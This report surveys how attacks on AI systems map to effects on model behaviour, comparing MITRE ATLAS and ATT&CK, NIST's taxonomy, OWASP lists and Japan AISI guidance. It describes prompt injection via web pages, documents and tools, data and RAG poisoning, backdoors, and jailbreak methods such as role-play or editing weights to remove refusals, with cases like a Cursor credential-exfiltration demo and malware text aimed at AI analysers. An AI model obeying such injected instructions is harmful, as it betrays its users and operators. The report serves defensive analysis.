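# Mapping attacks on AI systems to their effects on model behaviour

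## AI systems, attacks and effects: the basic terms

An AI system is software built around a machine learning model, a program that uses patterns found in data to turn inputs into predictions, text or images. Attackers can target it as they would any other software, for instance by stealing a password, or they can exploit the way the model learns and responds. Researchers call the study of attacks of the second kind adversarial machine learning. Security specialists have catalogued in considerable detail what attackers do. Explaining how an attack changes a chatbot's answers or a spam filter's verdicts is a separate task, which requires connecting the attacker's action to a part of the system, and that part to the model's behaviour.

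The vocabulary comes partly from computer security and partly from machine learning, and the two communities often use different words for the same thing. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology from the US standards agency NIST, is meant to give them a common language.

### The parts of an AI system

*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, divides an AI system into a training environment, where developers build the model, and an operation environment, where people use it. Data flows from the first to the second.

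An AI model learns from training data. For a language model, this is mostly text that the developer has gathered from the web, plus smaller sets of examples that people write or grade. The developer chooses the sources but has much less control over what they contain. Vassilev and colleagues note that publishers of large datasets sometimes supply a list of web addresses instead of the pages themselves, so whoever owns a listed site at the time of the download can change what the model learns from.

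Training is the procedure that turns data into a model. The developer's engineers control it, and the maintainers of any open-source code they use have a lesser degree of control. A language model is usually pre-trained on a very large body of text and then fine-tuned, which means trained further on a smaller dataset to suit it to a task or make it refuse harmful requests. A company that buys a model may fine-tune it itself, so several organisations often share responsibility for training.

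Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Normally only someone who holds a copy of the weights can change them. If the developer publishes them, anyone can alter their own copy. Even when the weights are private, customers may be able to adjust a version of the model through a fine-tuning service.

In the operation environment, the model's input comes from several sources. The company that builds the application writes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions usually placed before all other input. User input comes from anyone with access to the service. Many systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component finds passages relevant to the question in a document store and adds them to the input before the model answers. The staff who maintain the store can change its documents. When the system searches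 the open web instead, page authors can change the text it retrieves.

Tools are functions the model can call, such as a web browser or a database query. The application's builder chooses the tools and sets their permissions, but the results they return may contain text written by strangers. An agent is a system that calls tools repeatedly to carry out a task, and some agents also keep a memory of earlier sessions.

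The outputs come last. The operator may filter them, but nobody otherwise edits them directly. Other software may act on them without a human check, for example by running a command the model has written. Outputs can also become training data, since Kiribuchi and colleagues allow for operators who periodically fine-tune the model on data collected in use.

### Attacks on those parts

In data poisoning, the attacker alters the data a model learns from so that the trained model behaves differently. The change may be general, such as lower overall accuracy, or affect only a few chosen inputs. In model poisoning, an attacker with access to the weights or the training code alters those instead of the data, and can get similar results.

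A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, such as a certain mark in an image or phrase in a question. Poisoning is a common way to plant one. An attacker who uses poisoning has to act twice, during training to plant the behaviour and during use to supply the condition. In between, the model can pass ordinary tests.

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that the trained model gives a wrong output, without changing the model itself. In one well-known demonstration, researchers caused a classifier to misclassify road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. Real attackers tend to use cruder methods. Apruzzese and colleagues, whose work Vassilev and colleagues summarise, looked at 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. They identified 100 evasion attempts, which relied on simple tricks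 such as cropping and blurring and showed no sign of the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature.

Prompt injection is text or other input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when it arrives through material the model processes, such as a web page or an email, and the victim is then often a user who asked an innocent question. Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so nothing in the format marks a sentence on a web page as text to summarise rather than obey.

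### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists traditionally sort attacks by which of three properties they violate. Confidentiality means that information reaches only the people entitled to it. In a 2023 case recorded by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, an attacker could use a malicious website to take control of a ChatGPT session through a plugin and extract the conversation history. Integrity means that data and behaviour stay as their owner intends. PoisonGPT, a demonstration from the same year, violated integrity with a ready-trained language model modified to return false facts. Availability means that the system works when people need it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a proof of concept in which an injected instruction makes the model complete a long task before it answers the user.

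The scheme fits AI systems fairly well but not perfectly. Machine learning researchers tend to write "privacy" where security specialists write "confidentiality". For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth category, misuse, which covers users who bypass a model's restrictions to obtain harmful material. Kiribuchi and colleagues keep the usual three categories and classify bypassed safeguards under them. Both versions are coarse. A leaked system prompt and a leaked medical record both count as breaches of confidentiality, although a defender would treat them very differently.

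### From technique to harm

Catalogues of attacks distinguish between tactics and techniques. A tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage, and a technique is a way of achieving it. For example, an attacker whose tactic is to obtain login details may use the technique of dumping stored credentials from a machine. This standard example comes from MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* about ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacker behaviour against conventional computer systems. MITRE calls the specific way an attacker carries out a technique a procedure. An experiment always tests a particular procedure, so its result may not hold for the technique in general. ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, follows the same pattern and complements ATT&CK.

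Getting from a catalogue entry to its consequences takes a chain of four links:

technique → component changed → effect → harm

The component is one of the parts described above. An effect is a change in the model's outputs, actions, disclosures or resource use compared with a baseline, which is the same system on the same test without the attack. Harm is what the effect does to people, organisations or society. Many authors use "impact" for both. The impacts that Kiribuchi and colleagues list, such as model malfunction and computational waste, are mostly effects as defined here. The second link should be interpreted loosely, because some attacks only read a component. In model extraction, for example, the attacker sends many queries and uses the answers to work out the model's internals or build an imitation, while the model keeps working normally.

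For example, a shop might have a support chatbot that looks up policies in a document store. An intruder using a staff login edits the returns page to change the refund period from 30 days to 60. When a customer asks how long she has to return an item, the search component retrieves the edited page and the model answers 60 days. The technique is tampering with the document store, and the component changed is the retrieved documents. The weights and system prompt are unchanged, and the model correctly reports the false information on the page.

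The shop needs a baseline to measure the effect of the edit. Suppose it asks the chatbot 100 questions about refunds, and the chatbot gets 2 wrong with the original page and 95 wrong with the edited page. The effect of the edit is the difference, 93 additional wrong answers per 100 questions. Questions about delivery times should give the same results in both runs. If they do not, something else has changed too.

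The harm depends on what people do next. A customer who checks the printed receipt loses nothing. If a customer returns a coat on day 45, they lose the price of the coat unless the shop honours the chatbot's answer, in which case the shop bears the loss.

Specialists also disagree about what to call this edit. It adds a false statement but no instruction, so it fits prompt injection poorly, and it happens after training, so it is not data poisoning as defined above. Vassilev and colleagues call it knowledge base poisoning and treat it as a form of indirect prompt injection. ATLAS has an entry named RAG Poisoning, where RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation. Kiribuchi and colleagues also match that entry to prompt injection. Naming the component that was edited avoids most of the confusion.

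### Many causes, many effects

One attack technique can have several effects, and one effect can have several causes. Indirect prompt injection can violate all three of the classic properties, depending on what the injected text asks for. Kiribuchi and colleagues provide a table of attacks by impact, in which prompt injection appears under six of the eleven impacts, from leaked user inputs to corrupted internal data. They also trace model malfunction to data poisoning, evasion and Rowhammer, an attack that disturbs the memory chips on which a model runs. They drew these links from published work, so a link shows only that someone has reported the connection for some kind of model, not how often the attack succeeds.

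Such overlaps make it difficult to assign each attack to a single category. The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by objective, so model poisoning has three different identification numbers, and Kiribuchi and colleagues say this repetition makes the taxonomy harder for practitioners to use. The effect of one attack can also help an attacker carry out another. For example, an attacker who has extracted a model can use the copy to design evasive inputs for the original.

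Many causes, moreover, involve no attacker at all. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that flaws in design and implementation produce failures such as inaccuracy, and then set them aside as outside their subject. Someone who starts from a wrong answer cannot set them aside. The shop's chatbot could promise 60 days for any of these reasons:

| What happened | Component changed | Attack? |
|---|---|---|
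| An intruder edits the returns page | Retrieved documents | Yes |
| An intruder slips false examples into the fine-tuning data | Training data and, through it, the weights | Yes |
| A developer rewrites the system prompt and drops the instruction to answer only from the returns page | System prompt | No |
| The shop cuts its refund period from 60 days to 30 and nobody updates the page | None; the page is out of date | No |
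| The model misstates a correct page | None | No |

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page of the website ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied within the week and got no refund. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal found that it was and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees, which shifted most of the loss to the airline.

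Nobody in the case alleged an attack, but an edited document store would produce the same effect and harm, and the exact amount of the harm is on record. Air Canada did not tell the Civil Resolution Tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, so the decision does not show which component, if any, was at fault.

Comiter (2019) argues in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* that it is hard, perhaps impossible, to tell whether a neural network is being attacked or is just performing badly, because nobody fully understands what such networks learn. This is a good reason for caution about a model's weights, but it applies much less to a document store, where an investigator can read the page, compare it with last month's version and see who changed it.

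### Early accounts and the naming of ATLAS

Research on these attacks began well before it became prominent. Vassilev and colleagues trace evasion back to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013, groups led by Szegedy and Biggio independently found an effective general method for producing misleading inputs, and Szegedy's group showed that it worked on neural networks for image recognition. Poisoning appeared in 2006 against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and in 2008 against spam filters.

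Comiter, then a doctoral student at Harvard, wrote one of the early accounts for policymakers. He defined an AI attack as deliberately manipulating a system to make it malfunction, and he distinguished input attacks, roughly what researchers call evasion, from poisoning attacks. In his account, attackers want to cause damage, hide something, or make operators lose so much faith in a system that they switch it off. He also stressed that the weaknesses lie in how models learn, so no one can patch them like a programming error. His definition requires a malfunction, so it excludes attacks that only extract information. His scheme also omits prompt injection because the scheme predates the spread of chatbots built on large language models.

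When Microsoft surveyed 28 businesses, 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. Security analysts tended to see the risk as futuristic. In October 2020, Microsoft and MITRE, with contributions from 11 organisations, released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. They structured it like ATT&CK, which MITRE had started in 2013, so that analysts would not have to learn a new framework. They filled it with attacks they had vetted as effective against machine learning systems in actual use. Microsoft had found that attackers combine conventional techniques such as phishing with techniques specific to machine learning, and the matrix included both.

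A second version followed in spring 2021, with more contributors and more case studies. Eidson recounts in *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft* that the matrix's makers renamed it the Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems, or ATLAS, because they wanted a stronger name to encourage wider adoption.

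## Choosing a catalogue of attack techniques

An analyst can record an attack on an AI system using MITRE's ATT&CK and ATLAS or other catalogues. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes short lists of risks for developers, and the technology company Cisco has its own framework. Depending on the catalogue, an entry may be something an attacker does, a weakness in the software, a change in the model's behaviour or a kind of harm. The chain from technique to harm has to start with something an attacker does, but not every catalogue lists attackers' actions.

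### What each catalogue lists

MITRE divides ATT&CK into three parts. Enterprise covers company networks and cloud services, and the other two cover mobile phones and industrial control systems. Version 20 came out on 13 October 2026. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month, Enterprise has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, which are more specific techniques. The mobile part has 78 techniques and 47 sub-techniques, and the industrial part has 78 and 26. ATT&CK also describes 182 attacker groups, 971 pieces of software and 61 campaigns, so an analyst can look up who has used a technique before. ATT&CK suits the part of an attack that happens before the attacker interacts with a model, such as the theft of a staff password.

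Version 20 added "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" to Enterprise. Enterprise has five more techniques and four more sub-techniques than it had in April, so the additions are few. The security company Positive Technologies (2026) gave a reason for such restraint in *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update*: MITRE catalogues behaviour rather than tools, and AI makes attacks faster and cheaper without changing the actions involved. On that reasoning, a phishing email written by a chatbot would still be catalogued as phishing.

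ATT&CK therefore works well for describing attackers who use AI. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, coded 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Together, the account holders had used AI for all 14 tactics then in Enterprise. Anthropic chose accounts with enough detail to code, so the sample does not show how common each technique is. The sample also does not cover attacks on models, although ATT&CK touches on those. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre run by MITRE, reproduces an ATT&CK entry on invisible text characters that includes hiding prompt injections in emails and documents. An analyst who uses that entry records how the attacker hid the text but not how a model responded.

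MITRE bases ATLAS on observed attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams, groups that look for weaknesses in a system by attacking it with its owner's permission. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) explains that conventional security models remain essential but do not fully capture the attack paths that AI adds. Of the catalogues here, ATLAS is best suited to recording the steps of an attack on a model.

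OWASP's *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025* is a checklist for people who build software on large language models (LLMs). It calls all ten entries risks, but they are of different kinds. Prompt injection and data and model poisoning are attacks. Supply chain problems, improper output handling, excessive agency (more permissions or freedom to act than the system needs), and vector and embedding weaknesses are mostly flaws that an attack could exploit. The other four are effects: sensitive information disclosure, system prompt leakage, misinformation and unbounded consumption. Misinformation often involves no attacker. The mixture is not a problem for a developer deciding what to check before launch, but an analyst who counts incidents by OWASP category will be counting causes and effects together, and a single attack can qualify as both prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure.

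The *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, which OWASP published in December 2025, lists ten security risks for AI agents. They include goal hijacking, tool misuse, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, and cascading failures, in which one agent's error spreads to others. The list is useful for reviewing a design with several agents and shared permissions, but its categories are too coarse for reconstructing an incident.

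Cisco's *Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework*, also from 2025, arranges attacks by objective, technique and sub-technique, much as MITRE does. The main difference is that it includes harmful content, such as abusive text from a model, in the same scheme as security attacks. This should appeal to organisations whose security and content-safety teams would otherwise keep separate records. Analysts still have to distinguish what the attacker did from what the model produced.

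| Job | Catalogue to start with |
|---|---|
| Record how an intruder entered a network and moved through it | ATT&CK |
| Record the steps of an attack on a model, its data or its tools | ATLAS |
| Review the design of an application built on a language model | OWASP's list for LLM applications |
| Review an agent's tools, memory and permissions | OWASP's list for agentic applications |
| Track security attacks and harmful content in one scheme | Cisco's framework |

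None of these catalogues has a good vocabulary for describing effects on model behaviour. The NIST taxonomy and the Japan AI Safety Institute's tables are better starting points.

### Inside the ATLAS data file

MITRE (2026) publishes ATLAS as both a website and a structured data file. The July 2026 release contains 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques under 16 tactics. MITRE's *October 2021* (2021) release notes give 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 15 case studies, and its *Updates* (2025) gives 66, 46 and 33 for September 2025. Techniques and sub-techniques combined therefore rose from 112 to 178 in the ten months to July 2026. EC-Council, which trains and certifies security professionals, gives a total of 57 case studies, but its count of 170 techniques is now out of date.

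The catalogue is growing so fast that two analysts who code the same incident a year apart may disagree only because it has changed. Cunningham and Dotter describe monthly releases, so a record should state which release the analyst used. The release number is a safer reference than the date at the top of the file, which is 27 May in the July 2026 release even though MITRE revised many of the entries on 31 July.

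Fourteen of the 16 tactics link to a tactic in ATT&CK, so ATT&CK users will recognise them. They include Reconnaissance, Initial Access, Persistence, Credential Access, Exfiltration and Impact. The other two are specific to AI. AI Model Access covers the ways an attacker can interact with a model, from full knowledge of its internals to sending it ordinary questions through a product. It also includes access to the physical place where a system collects its data, since someone who can stand in front of a camera can influence what the model receives. AI Attack Staging covers preparation aimed at a particular model, such as training a stand-in for it or crafting misleading inputs. Attackers can do some of this on their own computers, where the defender cannot see it.

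One technique can appear under several tactics. AI Agent Tool Invocation, in which an attacker gets an agent to use its tools, appears under Execution, Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement. The agent may do the same thing in all three cases, such as run a database query. The tactic does not indicate whether the agent ran the query correctly, or whether it would have refused under other circumstances.

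Each technique also has one or more platform labels: Predictive AI for classifiers and similar models, Generative AI, Agentic AI, and Enterprise for conventional systems. Analysts can use the labels to narrow the list, and 27 entries apply only to agents. However, the labels are not entirely reliable. MITRE gives Evade AI Model only the Predictive AI label, yet uses it in a case study whose intended target is a language model. The entry for using a stolen web session cookie also has only that label, although its text is about chat histories and control panels for agents.

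The most difficult choices are between neighbouring entries. Suppose an agent reads a document containing hostile instructions. MITRE chooses the code largely by who controls the place the text came from:

- If the attacker altered a data source that the agent's tool trusts, the technique is AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning.
- If the text entered through one of the victim's public-facing channels, such as a support ticket, Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application may also apply.
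- If the agent fetched it from the attacker's own website, the technique may be Drive-by Compromise.
- If the tool itself is malicious and deliberately returns the text, the technique is AI Agent Tool Poisoning.

The model may receive identical words each time and respond in the same way, so four codes can stand for one effect. The distinction is still useful to defenders, because removing a bad document is a different job from removing a bad tool.

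### What the maturity labels mean

In September 2025 MITRE began to label each technique by the evidence for its use. A Feasible technique has worked in a research or academic setting, a Demonstrated one has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system, and a Realized one has been used by an attacker in a real incident. In the July 2026 file, 18 entries are Feasible, 92 are Demonstrated and 68 are Realized. Cunningham and Dotter describe a filter that lets users view techniques by label, which helps a team that wants to start with what attackers have already done.

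The labels show only whether a technique has been used, so one that works once in a thousand attempts can be Realized. Each label also applies to a whole entry, not separately to each type of AI the entry covers. Training Data Poisoning, for example, is labelled Realized and covers predictive, generative and agentic AI. One real case involving a classifier would be enough to justify the Realized label, even if nobody outside a laboratory had poisoned a language model.

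Some of MITRE's labels look wrong. It rates Deepfake-Assisted Phishing as Feasible, the lowest level, but the same entry cites incident reports of two frauds, one that cost the engineering firm Arup about $25 million and another worth $35 million that involved a Hong Kong bank manager. If the reports are right, the technique meets MITRE's definition of Realized. Direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types the prompt, is labelled Realized, while indirect prompt injection is labelled only Demonstrated. That lower label is not a good reason for a defender to postpone work on indirect injection.

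### How far ATLAS connects to ATT&CK

Of the 178 entries in the July 2026 file, 37 (28 techniques and nine sub-techniques) link to ATT&CK. All but one have the Enterprise label. Most of the 37 are conventional steps that also occur in attacks on AI systems, such as phishing, using stolen accounts and exploiting a public-facing application. Prompt injection, jailbreaks (inputs or modifications that get a model to bypass its restrictions), training data poisoning and RAG poisoning have no link to ATT&CK.

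The true overlap between ATLAS and ATT&CK is larger than 37 because some matching techniques aren't linked. ATLAS's User Execution technique, in which the victim opens or runs something harmful, has no link to ATT&CK's User Execution, although its sub-technique Malicious Link does. The ATLAS entry on acquiring web domains mentions the matching ATT&CK page in its text, but its link field is empty. Software that uses the link fields to translate ATLAS codes into ATT&CK codes would miss both matches.

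Other links lead to the wrong place. Exploitation for Credential Access and Exploitation for Defense Evasion both link to ATT&CK's T1211, which is correct only for Defense Evasion. Credential Access should link to T1212. Some cross-references within ATLAS are also wrong. The entry on using stolen session cookies cites AML.T0103 for the theft, but AML.T0103 is Deploy AI Agent, and cookie theft is AML.T0113. A person would spot these small mistakes quickly, but they matter more to anyone who draws statistics from the file without reading it.

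### What ATLAS counts as Impact

MITRE's Impact tactic is the natural place to look for changes in model behaviour. It contains nine techniques and ten sub-techniques, none of which has a link to ATT&CK. In this report's terms, some of these entries are effects, some are harms, and a few are neither.

| ATLAS technique | Effect on the model's outputs, actions or resource use | Harm |
|---|---|---|
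| Evade AI Model | Wrong output on an altered input | Depends on what gets past the model |
| Erode AI Model Integrity | Worse performance over time | Wasted time and money, lost confidence |
| Spamming AI System with Chaff Data | More false detections or more requests for human approval | Wasted staff time |
| Denial of AI Service | Heavy resource use, slow or missing answers | Loss of the service |
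| Cost Harvesting | Higher resource use | Higher bills |
| Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation | The agent deletes data | Lost data and services |
| Erode Dataset Integrity | None until someone trains a model on the data or a model reads it | Time spent correcting errors |
| Machine Compromise | None necessarily, since malware in a model file can run without changing the model's answers | Attacker controls the computer |
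| External Harms | None specified | Financial, reputational, societal or user harm, or theft of intellectual property |

Cost Harvesting has three sub-techniques: many cheap queries, a few expensive ones, and agents tricked into needless work. External Harms has five, one for each harm in the table, and Machine Compromise has two. External Harms is the only technique that consists only of harms. It is also the least informative about a model's behaviour, because a customer can lose money through a leaked password, a false answer or an unauthorised payment.

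ATLAS lists many effects on model behaviour under tactics other than Impact. It places LLM Data Leakage and Extract LLM System Prompt under Exfiltration, because the attacker aims to extract information. It places LLM Jailbreak under Defense Evasion and Privilege Escalation, and changes to an agent's memory under Persistence. A search limited to Impact would miss nearly every case in which a model disclosed information that should have stayed private.

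In the example of the shop with the false returns page, MITRE has entries for the attacker's steps and the final harm, but no good entry for the chatbot's additional wrong answers. An analyst could code the intruder's login as Valid Accounts, which has a link to ATT&CK, and the edited page as RAG Poisoning, since MITRE's description includes false information as well as hidden instructions. User Harm or Financial Harm would cover the customer's lost money. The closest entry for the wrong answers is Erode AI Model Integrity, but MITRE reserves it for a model whose performance an attacker degrades with adversarial inputs, and the shop's model is reporting the page correctly.

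### How links go stale

On 28 April 2026 MITRE released version 19 of ATT&CK. Its main change, according to the April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026), was to split the Enterprise tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth, which covers avoiding notice, and Defense Impairment, which covers weakening the defences themselves. The July release of ATLAS still had a single tactic called Defense Evasion, linked to TA0005, the number of the undivided ATT&CK tactic.

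Changing the number would not be enough, because more than a dozen ATLAS techniques serve Defense Evasion and would have to be divided between the new tactics. Hiding a prompt in text the colour of the background looks like Stealth. Editing an agent's configuration to switch off its security controls looks like Defense Impairment, but the same technique could count as Stealth if the edit only conceals what the agent is doing. Somebody has to reread each case and decide. Until then, a chart that combines ATLAS and ATT&CK records by tactic will be unreliable for this part of an attack.

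The same update made a second ATLAS link stale. Positive Technologies reports that version 19 made Impersonation a sub-technique of a new technique, Social Engineering (T1684). ATLAS still links its own Impersonation entry to the old number, T1656.

Mappings from techniques to defences also go out of date. Open Security Architecture, a project that publishes security design patterns, compared version 20 of ATT&CK with an official mapping, made for version 16.1, from ATT&CK techniques to the security controls in a US government standard. Of the 706 techniques and sub-techniques in Enterprise, 466 had at least one control, 96 were marked as having no applicable control, and 144 were not in the mapping. Nobody had yet recorded whether any control applied to those 144, about a fifth of the catalogue, so their absence does not show that they are undefended.

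A link can also break when MITRE reorganises ATLAS. *MITRE ATLAS*, a summary on an independent website, lists Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool among the additions of February 2026. By July that entry was gone, and ATLAS had a broader technique, Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts, with sub-techniques for datasets, models and agent tools. An analyst comparing incidents from before and after the change would first have to convert the older codes to the new ones.

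### Coding the OpenClaw incidents

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can make decisions and complete tasks without continuous human supervision. In *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, Sundar (2026) reports that MITRE mapped several security incidents involving OpenClaw to ATLAS. The team represented each attack as a sequence of steps and looked for what Sundar calls chokepoints, techniques that attackers rely on. If several attacks use the same technique, blocking it may stop them all, which is a good reason to use a common catalogue.

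According to the independent summary, the investigation produced seven new techniques. Six entries in the July file were created on 30 January 2026, ten days before Sundar's announcement, and appear to be among them. Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool was probably the seventh. The table gives the current codes and shows whether each step depends on how the model responds, which ATLAS does not record.

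| ATLAS entry | Tactic | Link to ATT&CK | Does success depend on the model's response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious Link | Execution | Yes | No, a person clicks |
| Exploitation for Credential Access | Credential Access | Yes, to the wrong number | No, the flaw is in software |
| Exploitation for Defense Evasion | Defense Evasion | Yes | No, the flaw is in software |
| Escape to Host | Privilege Escalation | Yes | Not necessarily, a change of configuration can be enough |
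| Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: AI Agent Tools | Resource Development | No | No, this is the attacker's preparation |
| Poisoned AI Agent Tool | Execution | No | Sometimes, because the tool may contain harmful code, misleading instructions or both |
| AI Agent | Command and Control | No | Yes, if the attacker controls the agent through injected instructions |

Most of these steps would work even against an agent whose model ignored every injected instruction. Knowing this helps a defender, who might otherwise spend the whole budget on making the model more resistant. The OpenClaw codes support only limited conclusions about models, because an attacker can compromise an agent by stealing a login token and changing a setting while the model behaves normally.

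When the model's response does matter, the codes record little about it. A step in an ATLAS case study consists of a technique, the tactic it served, a short description and a pointer to the next step. It has no fields for the model's version, the number of attempts, the attack success rate or a baseline. An agent that follows hostile instructions in one attempt out of fifty would get the same code, AI Agent, as one that follows them every time. The code would also stay the same if the operator replaced the model.

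Other case studies in the file show that a code does not even mean the attack had an effect. A malware sample called Skynet contained text meant to persuade AI analysis tools that the malware was harmless. MITRE coded the attempt as Evade AI Model and noted that the text had failed against the language models Check Point Research tested. MITRE also coded a later step as exfiltration, and noted that the malware only displayed the files it had collected. Someone who counts the codes without reading the notes will record a successful evasion and a theft, although both attempts failed.

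MITRE's harm codes can also describe possible harm rather than harm that occurred. In a demonstration against Cursor, a coding assistant, researchers got the assistant to send them credentials from a test system. MITRE coded the last step as Financial Harm because a criminal "could" have used such credentials to cause losses. In another demonstration, a researcher used a shared document to plant false memories in ChatGPT. The User Harm code in that case means that the victim "can be misinformed", and the case study doesn't count how many later answers were wrong. These codes are defensible in a catalogue of what attackers might do, but it would be a serious error to add these cases to real losses such as the damages that Air Canada had to pay Jake Moffatt.

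### Criticism of coverage

Security teams often measure themselves by coverage, the share of a catalogue's techniques that they can defend against or detect. MITRE's own Center for Threat-Informed Defense has criticised this habit in its *Blog Posts*. A study there of 144 detection rules for Windows found that matching rules to ATT&CK techniques does not by itself show how deep or how good the detection is. A follow-up used the behaviour of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies link to China, to show that a team can have high coverage of techniques and still miss some of the ways to carry them out.

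The criticism applies with more force to ATLAS, because some of its entries are very broad. LLM Jailbreak includes asking a model to play a role, disguising a request in another format, building up to it over several messages, and using an algorithm to search for text that works. It also includes editing the weights of a published model to remove its refusals. A filter on user messages acts only on the input, so it can't stop someone from running an altered copy on their own computer. If a team tests its chatbot only against role-play prompts and then marks LLM Jailbreak as covered, its managers can't tell from that label which methods were tested.

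MITRE has mainly responded to gaps by adding to the catalogue with outside help. It worked with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, on the agent techniques it released in September 2025, and Sundar invited other researchers to contribute after the OpenClaw investigation. Working with outsiders brings in people who see attacks first, but it may also tilt the catalogue towards the products they sell or study. The number of entries on a subject is therefore a poor guide to how common those attacks are.

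In July 2026 MITRE made its AI Agent Tool Poisoning entry more precise by dividing it into three sub-techniques, which cover a tool's description, its code and the answers it returns. A misleading description or answer works by influencing the model, but harmful code need not influence the model. In MITRE's example, an email tool sends the requested message and silently copies it to an attacker. A test of the model's resistance to hostile instructions could miss this attack, so the analyst would have to examine the tool's code or the emails that left the server.

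## Describing the effect on a model

After coding an attacker's steps, an analyst still has to describe how the model's behaviour changed. Two public schemes can help. NIST sorts attacks mainly by what the attacker wants to damage. The Japan AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) sorts them by method and lists the effects that researchers have reported for each. Neither scheme gives the size of an effect, so the analyst has to measure it.

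### How NIST classifies attacks

The NIST terminology of March 2025, AI 100-2, classifies an attack by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attacker acts, and the attacker's objective, capabilities, and knowledge of the system. The system may be predictive AI, which assigns labels or numbers to inputs, as a spam filter does, or generative AI, which produces content. The table applies these five dimensions to two attacks from earlier, the stickers on road signs and the false refund period on the shop's returns page.

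| Dimension | Stickers on a road sign | Edited returns page |
|---|---|---|
| System type | Predictive | Generative |
| Stage | Deployment | Deployment |
| Objective | Integrity | Integrity |
| Capability | Control of the input | Control of a resource the model reads |
| Knowledge | Anything from none to full knowledge of the classifier | Only that the chatbot reads the page |

Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities for predictive AI. An attacker may control the model, the source code, some of the training data or the inputs that the model receives in use, or may only be able to send queries. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction under which the attacker can alter training examples but not their labels. They list four capabilities for generative AI: control of training data, control of the model, query access, and control of resources such as web pages that the model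 reads while it runs.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where they know everything about the system, including its training data, to black-box, where they know little or nothing beyond the answers to their queries. Anything in between is grey-box. Researchers study white-box attacks to find the worst case, so a white-box result is a poor estimate of what an outsider could do to a commercial service.

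NIST defines three attacker objectives for predictive AI: availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. These correspond to the three classic security properties. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the model fail at its intended job and produce the predictions the attacker wants. Privacy compromise covers both the training data and the model itself.

The same three objectives apply to generative AI, although privacy also covers material the model can look up, such as a company's documents. NIST adds a fourth objective, misuse, for generative models. The attacker in misuse cases is often an ordinary user, and the eventual victim may have no connection with the system. NIST's index also lists supply chain attacks with the objectives, even though the term describes a way into the system.

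Of the five dimensions, the objective comes closest to describing an effect, but it is still very general. The sign and returns-page attacks both count as integrity violations, although the first makes a classifier misread the sign and the second makes a chatbot accurately repeat false information from the page.

### One method, several identifiers

NIST has three identifiers for model poisoning: NISTAML.011 for attacks on availability, .026 for attacks on integrity, and .051 for a poisoned model that comes from a supplier. Direct prompt injection has only one, .018, which NIST uses under all four objectives.

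Indirect prompt injection has a general identifier, .015, and others for particular results, including .027 for misaligned outputs, .036 for information that the model coaxes out of a user, and .039 for private data from connected resources such as an email account. The main text also uses .016 and .017 for attacks on availability, but the index omits both. In June 2025 NIST noted on its web page for Vassilev and colleagues' report that the first page of the index contains an error, which a future revision should correct.

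One analyst could therefore code a hostile web page as .015 and another could code the same page as .027, and both would be right. Anyone who then counted identifiers would mistake one kind of attack for two.

Kiribuchi and colleagues of Japan AISI object to repetition such as that between .015 and .027, which describe identical attacks. They instead sort attacks by technical method. Their single type for prompt injection corresponds to six NIST identifiers, and their single type for data poisoning to five. They also prefer "prompt injection" to "jailbreak", because "jailbreak" names the result, a bypassed safeguard, rather than the method.

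Their comparison slightly overstates the gaps in NIST's coverage. They find no NIST equivalent for adversarial fine-tuning, in which an attacker trains a model further to remove its safeguards. Vassilev and colleagues do describe this as "fine-tuning circumvention", but give it no identifier of its own.

Sorting attacks by objective also makes sense. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately repeat entries because the same technique can serve different goals, and the goal determines what an evaluator should test. Suppose a developer learns that someone has tampered with a model's training data. Knowing only that the attack was data poisoning isn't enough to choose a test. If the attacker wanted to make the model useless, its accuracy on an ordinary test should have fallen. If the attacker wanted to get one particular email past a spam filter, the ordinary test might show nothing, and the developer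 would have to test similar emails. If the attacker wanted to expose other people's records, the developer would have to test what the model reveals.

The attacker's objective can also determine which defence is suitable. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much an algorithm's output can reveal about any one record. It protects against membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. It gives no guarantee against model extraction, although an attacker may carry out both attacks by querying the model.

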